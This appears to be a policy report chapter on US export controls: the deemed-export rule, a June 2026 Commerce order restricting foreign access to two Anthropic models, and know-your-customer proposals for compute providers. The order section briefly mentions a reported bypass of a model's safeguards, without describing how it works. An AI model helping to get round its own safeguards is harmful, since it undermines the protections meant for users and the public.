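Finally, the engineer opens the recipe. This releases technology for producing the coatings, and the laboratory needs a licence first. Having a login that can open the file is not itself a release. But a manager who gives the engineer a password, knowing that the engineer will use it to read the recipe, needs the same authorisation as for releasing the recipe itself.

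If the engineer had a green card, the laboratory could share the recipe without a licence. If the engineer had recently become a Canadian citizen, the laboratory would apply the much looser rules for Canada. The rule exists because of concern about what the engineer plans to do, but those plans don't affect any of these answers.

### Many approvals and very few refusals

The inspector general's figures and those in the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) together cover eight years of applications.

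| US fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 968 | 89% | 3 |
| 2001 | 1,025 | 81% | 3 |
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 4 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 9 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 6 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 4 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 1 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | Under 1% |

BIS returned the rest without a decision, often because they were incomplete or no licence was necessary. In 2003, about 85% of applications were for people from countries that particularly concerned the inspector general, including China, India, Iran, Israel and Russia. BIS had a general policy of denying exports to Iran and Iraq, but from 2000 to 2003 it approved 78 of the 107 applications for their nationals. It relied on a 1997 legal opinion that the bans on exports to the two countries did not cover their citizens in the United States.

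Approvals usually came with conditions. For example, a licence might limit the technical level of what the foreign national could see, or require the employer to monitor their use of powerful computers. But the inspector general found that BIS did not inspect licence holders for compliance, so BIS had little way of knowing whether the conditions reduced the risk.

Three companies submitted 54% of the applications in the committee's recent figures. The committee concluded that many organisations didn't know about the rule or had found ways to work outside it. This seems likely, since about 500,000 foreign students were entering the country each year, though the exclusions would have covered much of what they learned.

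### The inspector general and the universities

The inspector general's 2004 report recommended a stricter rule based on a person's country of birth, so that someone born in Iran would need a licence for technology controlled for Iran even after becoming Canadian. It also recommended that BIS revise the definition of "use" so that operating a machine could be enough to require a licence.

The second proposal would have affected many university laboratories. Fermenters of 20 litres or more are on the control list because someone could use them to make biological weapons. Two of the nine universities the inspector general visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres in facilities usually open to any student.

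Universities objected strongly. *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004), published by COGR (an association of research universities) and the Association of American Universities, argued that the proposal would gut the fundamental-research exclusion and "compel discriminatory treatment of foreign nationals on campus". Universities would have had to track equipment as ordinary as GPS receivers and keep unlicensed foreign nationals away from it, while shops could sell the same equipment without these constraints.

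BIS asked for public comments in 2005 and received 311. Almost everyone who commented on country of birth opposed the change, and some questioned whether the whole rule was constitutional. Others pointed out that the inspector general had found no case of anyone illegally sharing controlled "use" technology. BIS dropped both proposals in 2006. It reasoned that citizenship or permanent residence is better evidence of loyalty than birthplace because people choose it.

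### The 2007 committee and later audits

BIS also set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, under Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In 2007 the committee concluded that the rule "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose". The United States no longer led in many fields, so a foreign government could often get the same knowledge elsewhere. The committee also noted that two people could get round the definition of "use" if each learned three of the six activities.

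The committee recommended strict protection for a few technologies with serious military uses and much less control over the rest. Organisations with good compliance records could become "trusted entities" and move people and knowledge internally without separate licences. For individuals, it wanted to replace the simple nationality test with an assessment of probable loyalty, based on their birthplace, past residences, citizenship and activities.

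Twelve business groups, including the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2008), questioned whether the recommendations were practical. BIS's *Record of Comments* (2008) contains views on covering fewer technologies and using broader criteria for a person's ties to a country. However, BIS kept the simple test, based on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and wrote it into the regulations in 2016.

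In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commerce Department screened visa applications from people overseas for possible unlicensed releases, but did not screen people already in the country who changed their immigration status. A student who took a job at a chip company after graduating could escape the check. That same year, the immigration service began requiring employers petitioning for certain work visas to certify whether the job needs a deemed-export licence. In 2020 GAO found that government guidance still did not adequately address problems common at universities, including how to apply the fundamental-research exclusion.

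### The professor and the drone project

Prosecutions under the deemed-export rule are rare. The committee cited a 2006 counterintelligence report to Congress that identified only one case that had gone to trial. To prove a violation, investigators usually need someone inside the organisation who can tell them what the accused knew, intended and had access to.

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing technology with foreign students arose under the arms-export rules instead. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control drones in flight. He gave a graduate student from China and another from Iran access to technical data from the project. He also took project material on a trip to China in 2006, although the university's export-control officer had warned him about the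 rules.

A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data was on the government's list of military technology. The appeals court ruled in 2011 that prosecutors only had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal.

Prosecutors had to prove what Roth knew about the law, but not that either student meant to pass anything to a government. This made the case much easier to bring than one that required proof of purpose. The case is weak evidence about the commercial rule, because Roth's project was military and he had received a warning.

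### Employers who excluded too many people

Some employers have excluded people whom export law allowed them to hire. The Justice Department has brought several cases under an immigration law that forbids some discrimination based on citizenship. The deemed-export rule used the same law to define the people it exempts, including refugees. An employer that rejects a refugee to comply with the rule may therefore be breaking the immigration law to meet a restriction that doesn't apply.

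In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a civil penalty of $365,000. According to the Justice Department, the company had combined its export checks with its checks on the right to work, and had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The export rules did not require this. The law firm Clifford Chance had settled for $132,000 in 2018 over staff it excluded from a document review, and Honda Aircraft for about $45,000 in 2019 over job advertisements that restricted applicants by citizenship. The department also sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum, but moved to drop the case in 2025.

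Several of these cases involved the arms-export rules, alone or alongside the EAR, so they don't show how much the deemed-export rule contributes. But both sets of rules allow employers to share technology with permanent residents and refugees, and employers seem to have made the same mistake under each.

The penalties may explain why, since General Motors paid far less for asking its workers for too much documentation than Cadence paid for selling to the wrong customer. A cautious personnel department would probably rather risk the smaller penalty. The settlements are also little guide to what happens to applicants on temporary visas, who generally can't bring a claim under the citizenship provision. An employer can avoid the delay and cost of a licence by hiring someone else, and the applicant may never learn the reason. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reports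 that tighter enforcement after September 2001 complicated the hiring of foreign-born scientists and engineers.

### What the rule can reach

A government can't inspect what a departing engineer knows the way it inspects goods at a port. The committee considered relying on visas or on secrecy classifications instead and rejected both. Visa officers mostly lack the expertise to judge new technologies in many fields, and they would have to decide before anyone knew exactly what the visitor would see. Classification would close off useful commercial technology altogether and encourage officials to classify too much. Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, but by then the knowledge has usually left the country.

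Counterintelligence evidence gives another reason to control access in advance. A 2006 report quoted by the committee found that most foreigners who tried to steal technology had not come to the United States to do so, and foreign governments had not sent them to steal it. They realized they had access to something valuable, then took it for money, recognition or patriotic reasons. Rules based on declared purpose have a serious weakness here, because even an honest answer about their plans on the first day would not have revealed the risk.

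The same report found that only a small fraction of the foreign experts in the country engaged in theft. According to the committee, other countries in the multilateral export-control agreements have no deemed-export rule and rely largely on visas and intelligence. Their example shows that a state can have strict export controls without licensing conversations between colleagues, but the US rule may still be necessary, since these countries may lose technology too.

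### Nationality in place of end use

The deemed export rule uses nationality to estimate the risk that a person will misuse technology. The licensing record suggests that nationality is a poor predictor for individuals. After reviewing each application, officials rejected fewer than 1% in most years, even though most of the people came from countries of particular concern. The Central Intelligence Agency stopped reviewing these applications in October 2001 because its checks had found so little. FBI name checks did find some derogatory information, but the inspector general did not report how much.

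The low rejection rate may have a more favourable explanation. Employers may not apply for people they expect BIS to reject, and conditions may make other cases safe enough to approve. On this view, officials use nationality to choose whose access to examine, then assess each case more precisely. That is a reasonable use of a crude test, but its benefit is hard to establish when nobody checks afterwards whether the conditions were met.

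The test also misses people who could help a foreign government obtain technology. A spy with a green card is outside the deemed-export rule, as is a naturalised American who later moves back to their country of birth. The committee noted that most export violations it knew of involved US citizens, whom the rule does not cover. This shows that a foreign government can find help from people outside the rule. It is not evidence that citizens are more dangerous than foreign nationals, because US companies employ far more citizens and the committee was counting violations of every type.

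A more accurate test would have to be more intrusive. A test based on country of birth would catch some people whose new citizenship means little to them, but it would also catch someone who left Iran as a baby. The committee's loyalty assessment could tell them apart, but only if officials investigated their lives and made a judgement that is hard to challenge. With BIS's simple test, an employer can at least find the answer in a person's immigration papers.

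Nationality matters to the national-security argument for restricting AI research, but not to the argument about careless developers. If the United States controlled unpublished source code for large training pipelines, a California laboratory with weak safeguards could still show the code to every American on its staff. A Chinese student at a US university, however, might need a licence to use it in a harmless study.

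## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict access to a hosted AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. The department was worried about cyberattacks rather than AI research, but its order is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a state can control who uses a frontier model. The order restricted access by nationality, using a legal power that depends on end use.

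### From launch to lifting

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software. In April, Anthropic had released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a few dozen organisations. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considered that model too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. The June order did not cover Mythos Preview, but some accounts confuse it with Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer, for example, writes that the model released in April was Mythos 5.

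The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

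Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found the bypass. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious it was and what happened next. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export law when that failed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

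Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could do what the bypass had allowed. Outsiders can't tell which side was right without the government's assessment.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks over the next two weeks. These led to a second letter, dated 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at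 any time".

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only for US organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, and it was now consulting the government about which partners could have it, even though no order was in force. It had also promised officials earlier access to some new models, computing power for joint research, and prompt warning of serious bypasses. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a fragile truce.

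### A military-intelligence rule applied to every foreigner

The order took the form of an is-informed letter, a tool BIS had often used before, mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the form is not new but calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second, a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

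An order based only on the first ground would have required a licence to serve the military-intelligence bodies of the listed countries, or anyone likely to pass the models on to them. The table compares how that rule and the actual order would treat five hypothetical people.

| Person | Does the military-intelligence rule aim at them? | Did the 12 June order bar them? | Did it still bar them from Mythos 5 after 26 June? |
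|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military-intelligence officer in Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian researcher at a university in Canada | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco | No | Yes | No |
| Indian engineer at an approved US power company | No | Yes | No |
| US citizen secretly working for the officer in Beijing | Yes | No | No |

The government could defend the order's breadth as a precaution. The officer in Beijing is unlikely to open an account in his own name, but he might use a shell company in Toronto whose requests could look like anyone else's. If Anthropic can't tell which foreign customer is working for him, excluding them all removes that risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every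 foreign person regardless of country or use. The precaution is also incomplete, because the officer could just as easily use a Delaware shell company with an American director.

The order fits the government's stated worry even less well. If a bypass turns a public model into a hacking tool, it does so for an American criminal as well as for a spy abroad. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, yet the order itself allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals.

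IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order covered foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This seems the most likely explanation, because export law generally doesn't restrict sales to Americans in the United States. A department that wanted to block everyone's access could therefore only order Anthropic to block foreign nationals.

The interim-controls clause might support a broader order, since it isn't tied to military intelligence in particular countries, but the department must follow a set procedure to use it. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for identifying an emerging technology. The head of BIS later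 testified that no interagency review had taken place. The department thus seems to have used a faster power, meant for particular countries and uses, to issue an order that only the slower interim-controls clause could plausibly support.

Mayer Brown describes a more tailored option. BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, using the holding category on its control list for items it has not yet classified. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered.

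### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both grounds assume that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses Claude. If the university in Canada asks Fable 5 for help with its pretraining pipeline, the weights stay on a server in the United States, and some text and code cross the border. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model.

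The weights are the easiest case because Rozenshtein regards them as the technology itself, so giving them to a foreign employee would probably be a deemed export. But a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, not the university. He adds that it could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

BIS's earlier positions are the main obstacle to controlling access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that a foreign customer's remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still keeps them on its website. BIS's 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release supports the same conclusion. Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture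 or source code.

The government can reasonably reply that BIS wrote the advisory opinions before companies sold access to models like Claude. An engineering program in the cloud carries out the calculations its maker designed, while a frontier model can write new software or explain how a machine works. Someone who can use the model may therefore gain much of what export law is meant to protect without possessing the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees this as the central difficulty, since export controls are based on an item moving from one country to another.

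According to the Harvard Law Review, the government will likely cite distillation as well. If customers can train another model on Claude's answers, giving them access might amount to slowly releasing the technology. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by repeatedly warning that Chinese laboratories extract Claude's abilities this way.

The journal responds by comparing model access to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Sharing object code is not a release even though the source code might be reconstructed from it, so it is hard to see why access to a model should be a release just because the model might be distilled.

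The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation can produce a working substitute even if the laboratory never learns how the original model works. A government might care more about that than about a reconstructed program. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it could justify limiting volume or banning suspicious accounts. It is a weak reason to bar a Canadian student who asks ten questions about homework.

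Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that individual answers could be exports. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If an answer contains such information, it may be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreign user would clearly release it. The theory would be strongest for an answer that helped someone design an advanced AI chip, since those chips are on the control list. It would be weaker for the university's pipeline, because ordinary training code isn't obviously necessary for any controlled item.

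The theory does not fit the June order very well. The letter restricted two models rather than particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. Most answers to foreign users would not involve such items. A rule based on this theory would block certain answers to certain people, which is much closer to a classifier than to a ban on foreigners. Rozenshtein acknowledges that to justify a blanket ban, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters were insufficient, which is what the two sides dispute.

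Anthropic might have had a further defence, because the EAR excludes software that its maker has disseminated widely. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible. But it would have been hard to combine with the company's best argument, which is that nothing has been exported because customers receive no software or technology. To claim the exclusion, Anthropic would have to say that customers do receive the software.

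Other laws would have caused different problems. The government can restrict services when a statute covers them, as the Treasury already does for some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. But the emergency-powers law behind those sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include Claude's answers.

Under the current rules, the argument that ordinary use is not an export looks stronger. The government has a good claim to control the weights and a possible claim to control some answers, but to justify the June order it needed a claim to control every use of the model by a foreign national.

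### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would settle part of this question. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the export-control statute to cover network access by foreign persons to items under US jurisdiction, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

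Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power, since Congress would not need to grant it twice. Rozenshtein makes a similar point. The argument has some force, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and one chamber's opinion does not change what the existing statute means. If the bill became law, BIS would probably still have to explain why a particular model is a controlled item, since it removed the only list entry for model weights in November.

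The same November rule deals with remote access to chips differently. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as an end-use control on the chips in the data centre, so BIS did not have to call a customer's remote session an export.

The rule does not cover access to models. This method would be difficult to apply to Claude because the weights that produce its answers may never have left the United States, unlike a chip shipped to a Malaysian data centre.

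### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a US litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), signalled that it would also seek an injunction to block its enforcement.

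MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarises the complaint. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was "integral to building and operating its platform", and that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, so the court never ruled on any of this. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

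HSF Kramer concludes that companies may get a faster and better result by cooperating with regulators than by suing them. This is sensible advice for a company whose main product is offline. But if every affected developer follows it and every order is short-lived, courts may never decide whether the government has the power it used.

### Questions from Congress

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans, asked twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. Besides the legal basis, they asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard, and what it would take to lift the restriction. A published rule would have settled most of these questions before Anthropic released the models.

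Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, addressed some of them at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order needed no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

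When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested the versions of Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the dispute, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says that the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. These reviews make the missing explanation more important, though they don't prove that the order was unjustified, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

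Kessler also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order of 2 June. That order invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and describes this as voluntary. On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, at the administration's request. Using the power once may have been enough to make other developers take officials' requests seriously.

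OpenAI's experience makes it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic, but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had declared it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government also sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order with criminal penalties after Anthropic had launched.

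### Users in allied countries

The order made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that access to American models is a privilege that Washington can withdraw in days. They recommend that other governments negotiate guarantees of access, run some models on computers they control, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They acknowledge that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic security failings.

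Some Europeans saw the order as a "kill switch" aimed at them. IAPP rejects this, noting that the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. That was true for the first two weeks, but after 26 June the government let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners. A power company in an allied country could therefore have been without the model longer than an American one, even if both wanted it only to defend their own networks.

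### What the order achieved

The order took effect faster than almost any other export control could. Within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use either model, which would have been impossible if the company had published the weights. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, not all users, but the company could comply only by withdrawing a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

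The shutdown does not prove that nationality checks are impossible, because ninety minutes is very little time to build one. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data. Anthropic may now be better prepared for another order, though its customers would lose some privacy.

Reddie mentions that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American partners, since it already knew who they were. But each partner would have had to sort its staff by nationality on a Friday evening. Anthropic risked criminal penalties if it let in someone the order barred, but no penalty if it excluded someone the order allowed, so a cautious company would probably have chosen a complete shutdown too.

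The second letter was much easier to follow because it replaced the nationality rule with an end-user rule based on a list of approved organisations. An Indian engineer at a listed American power company could use Mythos 5, while a British engineer at a British power company could not. The government made this change within two weeks. It also dropped the restriction on Anthropic's foreign staff, for whom the deemed-export argument was strongest.

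How much the order protected anyone depends on how dangerous the disputed bypass was. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, foreign hackers lost very little and nearly all the burden fell on ordinary users. If Sacks is right, the order closed a dangerous gap until Anthropic could fix it.

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that applies to users of every nationality. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The order may well have made Anthropic act faster, but a temporary suspension for everyone would have put the same pressure on the company and matched the concern better. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law, which Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write.

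The episode provides almost no evidence about evasion, because nobody could use the models and so no foreigner had a reason to borrow an American's account. These 18 days also give little indication of how well a nationality rule would work if a provider tried to apply it for a year. They don't show how a provider with fewer foreign customers, or one that already verified its users, would have responded.

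The order is also weak evidence about restricting AI research, because it covered every use of the models. If the government barred foreign nationals only from getting help with pretraining pipelines, the university in Canada and the reseller in Singapore would lose that help. The rival laboratory in California could still get it, as long as it kept its foreign engineers from seeing the answers.

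## Know-your-customer rules for computing power and for models

Any rule about who may use a model depends on someone finding out who the users are. Banks have done this for decades under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer does, before and during service. Since 2023, researchers and officials have proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips. In 2026, frontier model providers also began to check some of their users more closely.

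### What a bank has to find out

Suppose the reseller in Singapore opens an account at a US bank. The bank identifies the company from its registration documents, then looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Without this step, a criminal could open the account through a shell company, which has a legal name but no real business. The bank also estimates how risky the customer is and investigates further if the risk seems high.

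The checks continue after the account opens. If the reseller said it sells software subscriptions and then receives large payments from a metals trader, the bank should ask why. If the answer is unconvincing, the bank reports its suspicion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. US law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report, so the customer has no chance to respond to it.

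*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how slowly US banks began to report large transactions. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the duty to report them, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums among several accounts or days. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

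KYC has probably made it harder to hold a bank account under a false name, and it gives investigators records to follow once they have a suspect. It has been much less successful at stopping criminal money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze only about 0.2% of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system. That figure leaves out criminals who avoided the financial system because of the rules, and nobody knows how many did. Egan and Heim cite a cost of $40.7 billion for financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Banks also close the accounts of some charities and money-transfer companies because checking them costs more than the accounts earn. Similarly, an exporter may refuse a small order to avoid investigating it.

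### Proposals for rented chips

Egan and Heim want cloud companies to run similar checks on customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't take them back or control their use after they arrive. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and it already measures how much computing power each customer uses because it charges by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour).

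A customer near the threshold would give the cloud company its proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners. It would also describe in general terms how it plans to use the computing power. The cloud company would check the identities against government registers, watch for use that did not fit the description, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than developers typically use to build leading models.

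The rival laboratory in California would pass these checks easily. It has a real address and known owners, and could truthfully say it wants to train a large language model. The government would learn about the training run but would need a separate rule to stop it.

The university would also pass, and so would a customer that gave its real name but lied about its plans. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a stated purpose "can be difficult to verify in practice". Some cloud companies offer confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. The proposal therefore relies on information the cloud company already has, such as chip-hours and how the chips are connected.

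The same two researchers took the idea to BIS in December 2023, when Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) say that a government can't control the end use of exported chips but can control that of rented ones, because the volume of use can indicate the scale and potential risk of a project. This is a loose sense of "end use", since the volume doesn't show whether the customer will sell the model, study it or give it to an army.

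Heim and Egan advised barring only organisations on the Entity List, rather than all Chinese customers, from large amounts of computing power at first, and monitoring how much each region was renting. They argued that a wider ban would send customers to foreign cloud companies and lose the information that US companies get from serving them. If a serious danger appeared, the government could still cut off access quickly. The advice assumes that the government would notice the danger before a customer had finished training, since cutting off access after the customer has downloaded its new model would be too late to stop that training.

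Cloud companies might object to know-your-customer rules on the grounds that they already know their largest customers. According to Heim and Egan, in 2023 anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed large clusters for a particular customer. They reply that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common rule would give the government consistent reports. Their reply is convincing on this point, because a provider may know who is renting 20,000 chips and have no duty to tell anyone.

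A more serious gap is that some developers own their chips, so no cloud company checks them. Egan and Heim suggest extending the duties to companies' internal use of computing power, which would make the scheme a reporting rule for AI developers as well as a KYC rule. They also hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners would help expose shell companies. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it, so a cloud company would have to rely more on what the customer and its bank can show.

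### The cloud rule of January 2024

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

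ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, who asked what good it did to deny China chips if Chinese developers could "use our cloud to train their models". The article also quotes Jeff Watkins of the consultancy XDesign. He expected the proposed rule to raise costs for providers and customers, and to drive some customers to data centres outside the United States. He thought Chinese users might evade it through umbrella companies in the United States.

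Heim and Egan had already answered the objection about cost, at least for AI training, by pointing out that banks check every customer, while only a few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But their answer did not apply to the identity checks in the 2024 proposal, which also covered foreign customers of ordinary cloud services. A small web-design firm in Portugal that rented one server would have had to prove its identity.

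Identity checks also raise civil-liberties objections. To find out which customers are foreign, a cloud company has to ask American customers as well, and some people have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. A dissident, for example, may use one to publish material that would put them in danger at home. Hackers can also steal stored identity documents, and governments can demand them. These objections are strong against checking everyone who rents a server, but much weaker against a rule that applies only to customers renting tens of thousands of chips.

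The department does not seem to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which the training reports depended on, but left his own 2021 order in place.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, including Canada and Japan. The third contained countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, along with Macau. Most other countries, including Singapore, were in the middle tier, with limits on how many advanced chips they could import.

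The rule controlled chip rentals by attaching conditions to chip sales. To use the main licence exception, a buyer in an allied country had to sign a certificate set out in US BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The buyer promised not to rent the chips to companies from outside the first tier for training closed models above 10^26 operations, unless BIS agreed. A Canadian data centre could therefore have rented chips to the Singapore reseller for running a chatbot or training a small model, but not for training a very large one. The data centre could check the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing fairly well, but would have had to judge the purpose from whatever it could see.

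BIS gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, saying that it burdened US companies and that its tiers had offended friendly countries. In January, Gibson Dunn had advised clients to prepare for the rule because it expected the security concerns behind it to outlast the change of president. The firm was right that the concerns would last, even though the rule was not enforced. In November 2026 BIS addressed rented chips again in its rule on remote access.

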